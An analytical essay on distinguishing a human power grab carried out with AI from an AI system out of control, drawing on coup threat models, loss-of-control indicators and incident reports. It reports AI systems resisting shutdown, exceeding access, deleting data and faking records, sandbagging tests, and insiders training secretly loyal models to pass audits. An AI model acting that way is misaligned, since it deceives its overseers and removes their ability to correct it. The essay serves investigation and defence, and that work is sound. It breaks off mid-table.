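# How to tell a human power grab carried out with AI from an AI system out of control

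## The two explanations and what counts as evidence between them

AI systems now write software, operate computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and researchers worry that they could take part in a harmful concentration of power in two ways. In a *human-directed power grab*, people use AI systems to seize or concentrate control illegitimately. In a *loss of control*, AI systems act outside what anyone authorised, and the people running them can no longer reliably stop or correct them. The early stages of both could look much alike from outside, with accounts that have more access than they should, safeguards switched off and an AI system involved. Nobody has documented an AI-enabled seizure of power. However, investigators have had to work out whether a person or a machine was responsible for smaller incidents, and much of their reasoning applies here, although a would-be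 ruler has far more to gain from misleading them.

The people most likely to use AI to seize power already hold some. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes a head of state who deploys military AI systems that are loyal to one person, and a chief executive who uses a company's own AI to give its models a *secret loyalty*. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the model's *principal*.

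Loss of control is harder to define. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares a range of definitions and finds no common one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces two official definitions. The first, from the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, is humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The second, from the International AI Safety Report, is AI systems operating outside *anyone's* control, with no clear way to regain it. Under the second definition, a model that obeys a coup leader is not out of control, because somebody controls it. But some of the definitions in the *Playbook* are based on oversight instead, and those would arguably cover a secretly loyal model, which escapes the oversight of everyone except its principal.

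*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates passive loss of control, where people hand over decisions out of trust or competitive pressure, from active loss, where systems work around human oversight or against it. Active loss can come from deliberate design as well as from accident, which is another way the two explanations overlap. If someone builds a system to resist shutdown and then finds that it resists them too, the loss of control is partly deliberate and partly accidental. The useful test for an investigator is whether anyone can still steer the system, and if so, who.

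Whether a person or the model is behind the events determines what to do next. If it is a person, the urgent step is to suspend their access and move the records out of their reach. Replacing the model would help little, since the same person can give the next one the same orders. If the model is the problem, someone has to stop it, along with its copies and any successor it helped to train, and the employee at the keyboard is probably the best witness. Operators already misidentify causes on a small scale. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes operators who retrain a model when they need to quarantine its memory (the stored notes it consults), or who blame a user's instruction when the decisive input was hostile text that a tool had fetched. An investigator in doubt could suspend both the person and the model, but the engineer they lock out may be the one who knows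 how to shut the system down.

Which explanation is suspected also affects who can be trusted to investigate. A company's security staff cannot easily investigate the executive they report to. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, described the ideal conspiracy inside an AI company as a coalition of the team that shapes the model's values and the team that tests for hidden ones. The testers need not be involved if the people inserting a hidden loyalty can read the testers' code, because they can then train the model to pass the tests. If the model itself is suspected, the human staff may be reliable, but the AI tools they use to read the logs may not be, especially if those tools run on the same model.

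### Who acted, where the aim came from, who benefits

"Did a person do this, or did the AI?" combines three questions. The first, *actor attribution*, is who or what carried out the actions. The second, *origin*, is whether the harmful aim came from a human instruction, deliberate tampering with the model, or training that went wrong. (A system's "aim" here means only that its actions push steadily towards some outcome, whatever goes on inside it.) The third is who benefits.

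Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, show how far apart the answers on actor and origin can lie. They studied incidents that became public between February and September 2026 and that involved AI *agents*, meaning models with tools that take many steps towards a goal without approval of each one. They coded eighteen incidents separately, then resolved their disagreements. Each incident received a rating on four counts:

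- the setting, such as real deployment, a test or a simulation;
- how independent the source was of the developer;
- confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions;
- confidence in the stated reason, which could be "high" only with a controlled comparison or independent corroboration.

Of the sixteen rows in their table, thirteen have a plain "high" for the actor. Only one row, an academic experiment on price collusion, has "high" for the cause, and half have "low".

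Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises after being told in their instructions that they had no internet access. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed this mostly to the test set-up, partly because the models had stated in their *reasoning traces* (the text a model writes while working out what to do) that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards this convenient conclusion, which changed its explanation of the cause but not of who had acted. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore treat a reasoning trace as an account in the sociologist's sense, an explanation offered for conduct that may or may not match what caused it.

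Their ratings leave out incidents of human-directed misuse, so the table shows how hard it is to explain an AI system's conduct when no human is suspected, but not how well anyone can tell whether a human directed it. A secretly loyal model carrying out its maker's coup would also score "high" for the actor.

Origin can have two parts, because one party may choose the goal and another the means. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses short stories that vary who chooses each. In one, a user tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts. In another, the user asks only for money and the system chooses to hack. In a third, the system decides on its own to gain power and hacks the banks to pay for it. The second case is hard to classify. A political equivalent would be a candidate who asks an agent to win an election,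 and the agent breaks into the voter register. The candidate did not order a crime, but the agent is not yet out of control either, as long as it stops when told to.

Someone who benefits from a model's loyalty may have done nothing to bring it about. In *accidental loyalty*, a model comes to favour a particular principal through training, without anyone intending it. For example, a model might pick up loyalty to its makers from human writing, where such loyalty is common. Writers on secret loyalties therefore classify hidden aims by both origin and content.

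| | Loyalty to a principal | Some other aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | An employee of the developer doctors late-stage training data so that the model serves that employee | An extremist plants texts in the material a model first learns from, to give it an ideology |
| **Accidental** | A badly designed reward leaves the model loyal to the chief executive, though nobody wanted this | A model acquires a drive to preserve itself in the course of training by trial and reward |

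"Loyal to someone" and "someone did it" are separate findings, though they are easy to confuse because most of the cases people expect lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. In the other two cells, the second finding does not follow from the first. Proof that a model is loyal to the chief executive is therefore a good reason to investigate the chief executive, but it falls well short of proof that they did it. The table also leaves out plain obedience. A person can run a power grab with a model that follows instructions and has no hidden aim for even the most thorough audit to find.

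Deliberate insertion has to pass through a developer's access controls, so it may leave traces that a training accident would not. Those traces don't prove that a human was responsible, though. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that a misaligned AI agent doing a company's research could poison training data or put a backdoor into its successor.

### Mixed cases

Some of the most plausible scenarios involve both an ambitious person and a system with aims of its own. One commenter under the forum post *AI-enabled coups* describes a "divide and rule" scenario, in which a misaligned AI gains influence by offering greedy people chances to increase their power, much as the conquistadors did with local rivals. The human signs the orders and holds office, at least for a while, but the plan came from the AI. An investigator who looked only at who signed the orders would miss the AI's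 role, and removing that person would leave the AI free to find someone else to work through.

The reverse case is a human who wrongly believes the AI is loyal. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this possibility with Davidson as a reason for hope. A company that builds a model with a secret loyalty has shown that its models can hide their goals, so it should worry that the model is hiding a different goal from the company. Filan argued that even a comfortable executive who was 95% confident of the model's loyalty would be taking a one-in-twenty chance of starting an AI takeover.

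Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have sophisticated internal tests that it never trained the model to beat, while the model had learned only to fool cruder outside auditors. Davidson also expected deliberate secret loyalties to become feasible before models could scheme unaided, since a whole research effort can help a model pass tests that it could not work out how to pass by itself. The disagreement depends mainly on whether the model can game the company's private tests, and an outsider has no good way to know. Either way, emails proving that executives inserted a loyalty would show what the executives intended, but not whether the model was acting on that loyalty when it did the damage.

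Events after the seizure are also evidence, though commenters on *AI-enabled coups* disagree about how strong it is. One argues that a coup leader must trust the AI systems and cannot easily use other people to check them, since most people oppose the plan. This gives the systems an unusually good opportunity to take power themselves, so if they hand it to the leader anyway, their alignment probably worked. Another replies that humans who were useful to a misaligned system during the takeover might remain useful to it for some time afterward. The reply seems right about the early period, since the leader could still be in office after a month under either explanation. Stronger evidence would be whether the leader can reverse something the systems are doing and have it stay reversed.

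### How much a signal is worth

No single trace will settle a case like this, so it helps to be exact about how much each one should change an investigator's view. An investigator can do this with the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a trace is under one explanation than under the other.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Before seeing any evidence, an investigator puts the odds of a human-directed power grab against loss of control at 1 to 4. The signal is a login from a particular executive's account just before the safeguards went off. Suppose such a login would turn up in 60% of human-directed cases and in 20% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, and the rule for updating is to multiply:

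posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 cases, 20 are human-directed and 80 are not. The login appears in 12 of the 20 and in 16 of the 80, and 12 to 16 is 3 to 4, a 43% chance that a human directed the events. So the signal has tripled the odds and loss of control is still the better bet. A *missing* login is informative as well: it occurs in 40% of human-directed cases and 80% of the others, which halves the odds to 1 to 8. (That assumes an intact log. If the executive could have deleted the entry, its absence means much less.)

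The conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody has a good one. On AXRP, Davidson guessed at a 10% risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States and about the same for an AI takeover, while calling the figure "very made up". The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gives a range of 2% to 20% for a chief executive using AI to become dictator, if no AI takeover happens first. These are guesses about how the century goes, but an investigator needs the odds among incidents that come to light, which could be quite different. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that an AI system's accumulation of power, through thousands of small adjustments, might look natural and even beneficial to observers, as a human-led coup would not. If so, the incidents people notice over-represent human culprits. With even prior odds, the same login would give 3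 to 1 instead of 3 to 4. Two investigators who agree completely about the evidence can differ that much, which is a good reason to report the likelihood ratio separately from the conclusion.

Now add a second signal, a payment for extra computing power approved from the same executive's account, again with 60% and 20%. It is tempting to multiply by 3 once more and arrive at 9 to 4, a 69% chance of a human hand. That would be correct only if, within each explanation, seeing one signal made the other no more likely. But an AI agent that had obtained the executive's password would produce both. The correct calculation uses the second signal's probability *given that the first has appeared*:

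combined ratio = ratio for the login × ratio for the payment, given the login

Suppose that when the login appears, the payment follows in 90% of human-directed cases and 75% of the others. The second ratio is then 1.2, the combined ratio 3.6 and the posterior odds 3.6 to 4, or 47%. The payment raises the estimate by four percentage points instead of twenty-six. If a stolen password and a guilty executive each always produced both traces, the payment would add nothing.

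Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that many copies of one model may do the same thing simply because they respond alike to the same material, even when it looks like a conspiracy or a common order. Ruling that out would require logs showing what each agent saw and in what order, as well as comparison runs in which the agents share no communication channel.

### Staging

A guilty party may have staged these signals, which the analysis so far does not account for. A human culprit benefits if the event looks like a malfunction, and a misaligned system benefits if someone appears to have ordered the event, because investigators will then suspend that person and leave the system running.

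The human's incentive to blame the AI is partly legal. Monash Lens' *The rise of the 'machine defendant'* describes how the makers of an AI system might escape liability by arguing that its unexpected actions broke the chain of causation. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still bring evidence about cause and foreseeability, according to CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025). But a person trying to take over a state is unlikely to be worrying about civil damages. Criminal charges and public opinion matter more, and the person can still blame the AI when facing those.

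Falsely blaming the AI system may also work. When about 160 online participants read Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking stories, they gave the user an average blame score of 87 out of 100 if the user had specified the hacking. If the system had chosen the hacking, the user's score was about 50, and it was no lower when the system had also chosen the goal. The stories stated as fact who had decided what, so the experiment measures how people assign blame once they have been told who was responsible for each decision, not whether they would believe a false account. Still, the results suggest that a culprit who convinces people that the system chose the means, even if not the goal, would get most of the possible reduction in blame.

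Staging weakens a piece of evidence by lowering its likelihood ratio. Take another invented signal, a reasoning trace in which the model sets out its own plan to gain power. Suppose it appears in 60% of loss-of-control cases and, when nobody is staging anything, in 10% of human-directed ones, a ratio of 6 in favour of loss of control. If half of all human culprits plant such a trace, it will appear in 55% of human-directed cases (all of those who plant it, plus a tenth of the rest). The ratio then drops to about 1.1, so the trace barely helps to distinguish the two explanations, even though it looks as damning as before.

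The harder a signal is to fake, the stronger it is as evidence. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) applied this principle in *Signals in the Noise*, where they rated twelve observable traces of AI systems operating outside human control. They gave the lowest value to activity too fast for a human, such as posts less than a millisecond apart, because it is "easily mimicked" by anyone who writes a script. Misalignment itself can also be mimicked: *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites a study in which an outside attack that poisoned shared memory looked like a fault in the model.

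Evidence of a human order is no more reliable. During the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, one agent hesitated, then went ahead after reading another agent's message, "GO authorization arrived!" In a log, that line could look like an order from a human superior, even if nobody was trying to deceive an investigator.

How hard a signal is to fake depends on who is faking it. A chief executive may be able to rewrite the company's internal logs but not a bank's. An agent with access to a message system can forge an instruction, but it cannot have attended the meeting where someone supposedly gave it. *Log custody*, meaning who holds the records and who can alter or withhold them, is therefore part of the evidence. Bollinger and colleagues found that outsiders cannot access many of the most diagnostic traces, such as a model's internal telemetry. Lemieux and Abouzeid observe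 that the organisation operating an agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing of disclosure. In a suspected power grab from inside an AI company, that organisation is a suspect. Its account deserves most weight where it goes against its own interest, as Anthropic's did in September 2026, when the company withdrew an explanation that had been more favourable to its models.

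## Two published threat models: AI-enabled coups and loss-of-control indicators

Two documents describe in some detail what investigators might look for. *AI-enabled coups*, published by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar in April 2025, mostly describes people: who gives AI systems their orders, who can use the best ones, and who has lost a job to them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes how the systems themselves behave. Neither team set out to distinguish a human-directed power grab from a loss of control, and a monitor who relied on only one of the documents would probably miss the threat described in the other.

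### What a monitor could see before a coup

Even dictators depend on soldiers, who can refuse to fire, and civil servants, who can stall or talk to a journalist. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence, and they name three risk factors: AI workforces that are openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that help someone take power, such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. All three assume AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Each makes a coup easier, but finding one of them does not show that anybody has started a coup. Their paper offers scenarios and safeguards but no monitoring scheme, so most of the observable signs have to be inferred.

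"AI-Enabled Coups" describes quite mundane scenarios in which AI systems are openly loyal to leaders. In one, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction, after managers reject further ethical limits as bad for productivity. In another, a president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks, and continues despite resignations. In a third, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict.

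We can infer from these scenarios that a monitor should compare successive versions of a system's written instructions, look for changes in whose orders prevail, and compare the dates of those changes with the dates of dismissals and resignations. The people who left are valuable witnesses because they know what they objected to and the organisation no longer controls what they say. However, the paper points out that leaders want loyal systems for everyday reasons, even if they never intend to seize power. A general demand for responsiveness is therefore weak evidence. An instruction to ignore one particular check, such as a court's power to block an order, would be stronger evidence because efficiency is a poor explanation for it.

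Fewer people are likely to witness the creation of a secret loyalty. In the main scenario of the paper on AI-enabled coups, a chief executive has an AI workforce make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and each generation passes the loyalty on until loyal systems reach the military. In 2025 this would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. If AI systems do the work, there may be no colleagues left to notice. The replacement of human researchers is therefore worth watching, although companies have many other reasons to automate.

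The authors recommend that several people review all the code used in training, and that developers take a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and keep copies in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so it changes if the weights are altered. A mismatch would show that the model had changed since training, but not who changed it. The method would also miss a loyalty inserted during training, because the fingerprint is taken afterwards.

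They also warn that a principal could tell a loyal model to underperform on tests to hide its abilities, and that such a model could help its principal fully while giving everyone else worse help. A monitor could look for the first by comparing the model's test scores with its performance in daily work, and for the second by comparing the answers that different people receive.

Exclusive access should be easier to measure. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that executives may demand unmonitored use of the strongest models, citing productivity or legal liability, that heads of state may do the same, citing national security, and that senior figures may steer computing power towards their own projects. A monitor could count the people who can use the strongest model, list each exemption from logging and who approved it, and trace where the computing power goes.

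Careful developers restrict access too, which makes restricted access an ambiguous sign. The 2026 forum post *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* discusses Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release. The post argues that such a model makes some routes to a coup more plausible, because a smaller group could now cause targeted disruption. Restricting access can therefore protect the public from hackers while leaving a powerful tool with a few insiders. The restriction would be more worrying if no auditor or legislator shared the access, or if the logging covered everyone except the chief executive.

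Outsiders can see resignations and public orders, but the company holds the access lists, fingerprints and records of computing power.

### Warning signs of a loss of control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed their method from American intelligence work. During the Cold War, analysts listed the steps an adversary would probably take before an attack, such as moving troops, and then watched for them. An *indicator* is a step on the list, and an *indication* is evidence that somebody has taken it. In the AI version, resistance to shutdown is an indicator. One indication comes from an experiment by the research group Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials.

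Cold War analysts knew who the adversary was and wanted to know whether it was about to attack. The framework keeps that assumption, with the AI system as the adversary, and so it is better suited to judging how serious a problem is than to finding out who caused it. Its seven indicators are:

- *scheming*, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals behind an appearance of alignment, with signs such as missing reasoning traces and invented justifications;
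- *manipulation* of vulnerable users, of the system's operators or of other AI systems, for example to gain access;
- *deception*, the systematic creation of false beliefs, including the hiding of capabilities during tests;
- *self-preservation*, meaning the avoidance of shutdown, correction or replacement;
- *unauthorised resource acquisition*, such as taking permissions, data or network access beyond the authorised limits, or recruiting people to help;
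- *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal that happened to coincide with the right one in training;
- *model and behaviour drift*, a gradual loss of safe behaviour during use, which in a more worrying future form includes systems that modify themselves.

Goal misgeneralisation is the least intuitive of these. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which during training had always led to the coin.

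The categories overlap a good deal. In 2025 a coding assistant wiped a company's live database, created over 4,000 fake user records to cover the loss and wrongly told its operators that they could not restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify this episode as deception, self-preservation and scheming. An investigator who multiplied a separate likelihood ratio for each indicator would count the same conduct several times. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also count the insecure code that AI assistants often write as goal misgeneralisation, which stretches the term to cover ordinary bad work.

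The framework grades severity from 0 to 5:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
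| 5 | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explained that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. In a suspected coup, it also matters which people can do so. If the security team cannot recall a system but the chief executive can, the team may think it is facing Level 4 even though the chief executive still controls the system.

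Applying the levels takes judgment. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), analysts placed that summer's incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2. They were most concerned by a case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. For its cyber tests, the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

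The analysts found three indicators in that case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The testers found no evidence of resulting harm, which counts against Level 4 if that level requires all of its criteria at once. Level 3 is harder to rule out, because two indicators in one system appear to be enough for it.

The maintainer saw only strangers pushing bad code, which a human attacker could also have arranged. Outsiders know that an agent did it because the organisation running the test had the records and published them. The Institute for Security and Technology still asked what the prompts in these tests said, because they would help distinguish a model's own behaviour from limits that humans had specified badly.

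The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a tabletop exercise, a simulated crisis with assigned roles, held in Washington in April 2025. Participants represented American agencies and foreign governments. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, and then signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough to human-level AI. They struggled with how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it.

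After another exercise in June, the institute concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI systems could do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also concluded from the exercises that policymakers had little idea what a loss of control might involve. These are the organisers' impressions, without published scores or a list of the teams' decisions. The April scenario did make participants weigh a machine failure against human interference, but the human suspects were foreign. If the suspect had been the company's own chief executive, the crisis team might well have begun by calling that person for an explanation.

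### The seven indicators and a secretly loyal model

The table lists, for each of the seven indicators, whether a model that secretly serves a person would also show it. Neither document makes this comparison, so the answers are inferences from the two sets of definitions.

| Indicator | Would a secretly loyal model show it? | Does it separate the explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Yes, since a secret loyalty is a hidden aim | No |
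| Manipulation | Yes, against people who stand in the principal's way | Slightly, if the supposed principal is also a victim |
| Deception | Yes, including poor results on purpose in tests | Slightly, if one person reliably gets the truth |
| Self-preservation | Yes, except perhaps when the principal gives the command | Yes, if it stops for the principal and for nobody else |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Less often, if the principal can simply approve the resources | Partly, depending on the principal's rank and where the resources go |
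| Goal misgeneralisation | It could fail in ways that look the same | Only after experiments trace the cause in training |
| Model and behaviour drift | Yes, if someone alters the model in stages | Partly, if independent records show who changed it |

Scheming, manipulation and deception mostly show that something is wrong, without showing whether a person or the AI is responsible. The two documents sometimes describe the same observation. Davidson and colleagues warn of a leader who tells a model to underperform on tests, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list the deliberate hiding of capabilities during tests as a form of deception. An examiner would see the same low score in both cases. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also list attempts to influence the training data of future models under deception, and a secret loyalty would pass from one generation of models to the next in the same way.

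Whom a model deceives is weak evidence of whether a person is directing it. A loyal model has no obvious reason to mislead its principal about what it is doing, whereas a model with its own aims would have to at some point. But the second kind might keep a useful executive well informed for a long time first, and a guilty executive can always claim to have been deceived. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues come close to asking where deception originates when they call it most concerning if a model learned it as a tactic rather than being explicitly trained to deceive. An investigator would need the training records to tell which had happened, because a transcript of the lies would not be enough.

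Self-preservation can be much more informative, because the monitor can vary who gives the command. Palisade's figure allows a rough calculation. If a model with no loyalty to anyone resisted shutdown as often as o3 did, it would stop on 21% of commands, whoever gave them. Suppose a loyal model always stops for its principal. If the system has ignored everyone else and then stops for a particular executive, the likelihood ratio in favour of loyalty to that executive is

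1 / 0.21 ≈ 4.8

and if it stops three times out of three, the ratio is

1 / 0.21³ ≈ 108

provided that the trials are independent. Somebody else of equal rank would have to try as well, since an ordinary model may also give senior staff priority. The test works in one direction only. An executive who expects it can tell the model beforehand to ignore any command to stop given in front of witnesses, so a failure to stop does not clear the executive. And success would establish loyalty without establishing that anyone planted it.

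When a model acquires resources, the suspect's position matters a great deal. A chief executive who wants more computing power can approve it, so a model stealing it suggests that no such person is behind the theft. A junior employee or an outside hacker can't approve it and might well have a model steal it. Where the resources end up is also useful evidence, especially if a cloud provider or a bank has a record of it. But this kind of theft doesn't require an ambitious human or a machine with long-term plans. The Institute for Security and Technology found unauthorised resource acquisition in every case it examined in August 2026, and judged that the agents were apparently focused on completing their immediate tasks.

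Unlike the other indicators, goal misgeneralisation is named for an explanation of the behaviour. A monitor sees only that a model did well in training and does harm in a new setting, and a planted loyalty could produce the same behaviour. The pattern of failures can help distinguish the two, since the CoinRun agent failed wherever the coin was in an unfamiliar place, while a loyal model should fail where its principal's interests are at stake. A developer could also retrain a copy without the suspicious data. If the behaviour disappears, the data caused it, although someone would still have to find out how the data got there.

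Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat unlogged changes to a model as a sign that the system may be modifying itself, but an engineer secretly tampering with the model would leave the same sign. Fingerprinting the model regularly would narrow down when the change happened. The investigator could then check which people or AI agents had the necessary access at the time.

All of this concerns *secret* loyalty. A model that openly obeys a leader may show none of the seven indicators, since it has no hidden aim and stops when told. The systems used in such a coup could remain at Level 0 throughout. If power is concentrating quickly and the AI systems involved show no sign of misbehaving towards the people who command them, that is some evidence of a human-directed power grab. A monitor who only watches for misbehaving AI would miss this evidence.

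A model that is trying to prevent a coup could also match the loss-of-control indicators. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems refuse to help insert secret loyalties and alert independent parties to requests for help with a coup. In the logs, this might look like disobedience followed by an unexpected outside connection, which is one of the framework's signs of unauthorised resource acquisition. The leader could then accurately report that the AI is refusing orders and contacting outsiders, and ask for permission to replace it. Anyone considering that request should first find out which order the system refused.

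### Shared defences and conflicting ones

The distinction may matter less for prevention than for investigation, because most of the routes to power are open to both a person and a misaligned AI system. Either could hack autonomous weapons, secretly build a military force or corrupt the next generation of models, and a defender can block any of these routes without knowing who would have used it.

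A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* finds that most of the defences reduce both risks. Alignment audits, which look for hidden aims, can catch loyalty to a person as well as an aim nobody intended. Security against tampering makes it harder for an insider to plant a loyalty or for a misaligned model to pass its aims on to its successors. Clear rules for AI in government and the military leave fewer gaps for either a person or an AI to exploit. Proper limits on human power-seeking would also weaken a misaligned AI's "divide and rule" strategy, because fewer people could accept its offers of power.

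The same commenter argues that anyone attempting a takeover would make a loss of control over AI more likely. The plotter might train models to hide loyalties and beat audits, deploy them without proper safeguards, and carry out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them. Stopping the plotter would therefore also remove some of the risk of losing control.

The clearest exception is a single national AI project. Davidson and colleagues accept that centralising development could ease competitive pressure, allow more safety work and make models harder to steal. But if one project had a large lead, nobody outside it could check its models properly. Its own audits would also be unreliable, since the AI systems carrying them out might share the loyalty they were looking for. The commenter likewise guesses that centralisation would lower the risk from misaligned AI and raise the risk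 of a human takeover. Deciding whether to centralise therefore requires some view of which threat is greater.

Guarding against both threats also makes it hard to decide how obedient AI should be. To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want autonomous military systems that sometimes refuse an order even when a leader insists it is legal, but people trying to prevent a loss of control want systems that accept correction. In the forum discussion, one participant prefers AI that follows human intentions because people can adjust it later, whereas built-in values that turned out badly might be impossible to undo. Another replies that a model already needs some values of its own to refuse to help with a bomb or a coup.

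A system could refuse an unlawful order and still allow people to switch it off. This removes only part of the conflict, because a leader who controls the switch can replace the system with one that will obey.

Efforts to prevent a coup can also resemble one. A participant in the same discussion imagines leaders who respond to the danger by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. The reply was that this is "just doing a coup before someone else does." In either case, a monitor would see staff being replaced and access being narrowed, and the leaders might sincerely believe they were protecting the country.

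Some participants go further and ask whether preventing human takeovers is worth it at all, if a human takeover would pre-empt a worse one by AI. One of them supposes that a human takeover destroys 10% of the value of the future and an AI takeover destroys nearly all of it. Let *p* be the chance that AI would otherwise take over. A human takeover then saves 90% of the future's value with probability *p*, and costs 10% of it with probability 1 − *p*:

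expected gain = 0.9*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.1

On these assumptions, a human takeover is an improvement whenever *p* is above 10%. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be about as bad as rule by misaligned AI will reject the assumed values and therefore the conclusion.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of a human takeover doesn't depend on how well alignment has gone. Another participant disputes this, arguing that AI systems that hand power back to a coup leader were probably well aligned, so successful human takeovers would mostly happen in worlds where *p* was low. If *p* were 4% in those worlds, the expected gain would be −0.06.

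A third view is that a successful coup should make people more worried about the AI systems themselves. Almost nobody wants a coup, and audits and good security would have made one harder, so a society that neglected them has probably neglected basic alignment work too. This seems at least as strong as the argument from the handover of power, since the neglect would be visible before anyone knew how the systems would behave. The participant who made the handover argument partly conceded, and said that some of the disagreement was about definitions. If AI systems are almost certain to prevail eventually and keep a human leader in office only because it is convenient for international politics, two people could agree about everything that had happened and still disagree about whether to call it a human takeover or an AI takeover.

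## Public AI agents with unknown operators: Moltbook and the matplotlib blog post

In both threat models, most of the evidence is inside an organisation. Someone who encounters an AI agent on the open internet has much less evidence, often only what the agent published and when. In early 2026, outsiders twice tried to work out from this kind of evidence whether a person was directing an agent. The first case involved a social network called Moltbook, and the second an agent that had attacked a volunteer programmer in a blog post.

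The agent that wrote the blog post and most of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025 that lets a language model act as an agent on its owner's computer. The owner can use almost any model. OpenClaw agents differ from one another mostly in a few text files, which *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes in detail. SOUL.md, the persona file, sets out the agent's character and values, and the software loads it every time the agent starts up. Another file, HEARTBEAT.md, sets what the agent does on a regular schedule. Both the owner and the agent can edit these files, and an attacker can get the agent to edit them by planting instructions in something it reads.

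Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum for AI agents. Within days there were posts about the agents' own consciousness, a religion called Crustafarianism and the obsolescence of humanity, and many people took these posts to be spontaneous. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang et al., 2026) also describes the religions as spontaneous, although it reports 21 times as much pro-human sentiment as anti-human. The owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism said it had happened "while I slept". But in *Moltbook*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander noticed that agents on the site were much better at starting religions than at keeping them going, and suspected that a human had helped with Crustafarianism.

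Poor security made it harder to tell who was behind a post on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected and traced its claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media found that the exposed system let anyone post as any agent, so a post under an agent's name might have come from the agent, its owner or a stranger.

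### A timing test for human prompting

Ning Li, who works at Tsinghua University, looked for human involvement mainly in the timing of posts. An OpenClaw agent wakes on a regular cycle, which on Moltbook was at first about every four hours. It reads the site, posts something or doesn't, and goes dormant again. An owner who tells the agent to post something right away breaks this rhythm. The test works as follows:

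1. Take every account with at least five posts, and ignore its comments, because an agent may reply at once when somebody mentions it.
2. List the gaps between consecutive posts, leaving out any shorter than a second as probable duplicates.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps (roughly, how far they tend to lie from their average) by their mean. The result is the *coefficient of variation*.
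4. Class the account as autonomous if the coefficient is below 0.5, as human-influenced if it is above 1.0, and as mixed if it falls in between.

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation about 0.07, so

coefficient of variation = 0.07 / 4.0 ≈ 0.02

Another agent leaves gaps of 0.2, 12, 0.3 and 3.5 hours. The mean is again 4.0 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.8, so

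coefficient of variation = 4.8 / 4.0 = 1.2

Both agents post every four hours on average, and only the spread of the gaps between posts distinguishes them. Dividing the spread by the mean gap also makes it possible to compare agents that post hourly with agents that post once a day.

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had posted often enough to classify.

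| Coefficient of variation | Li's classification | Accounts | Share of those classified |
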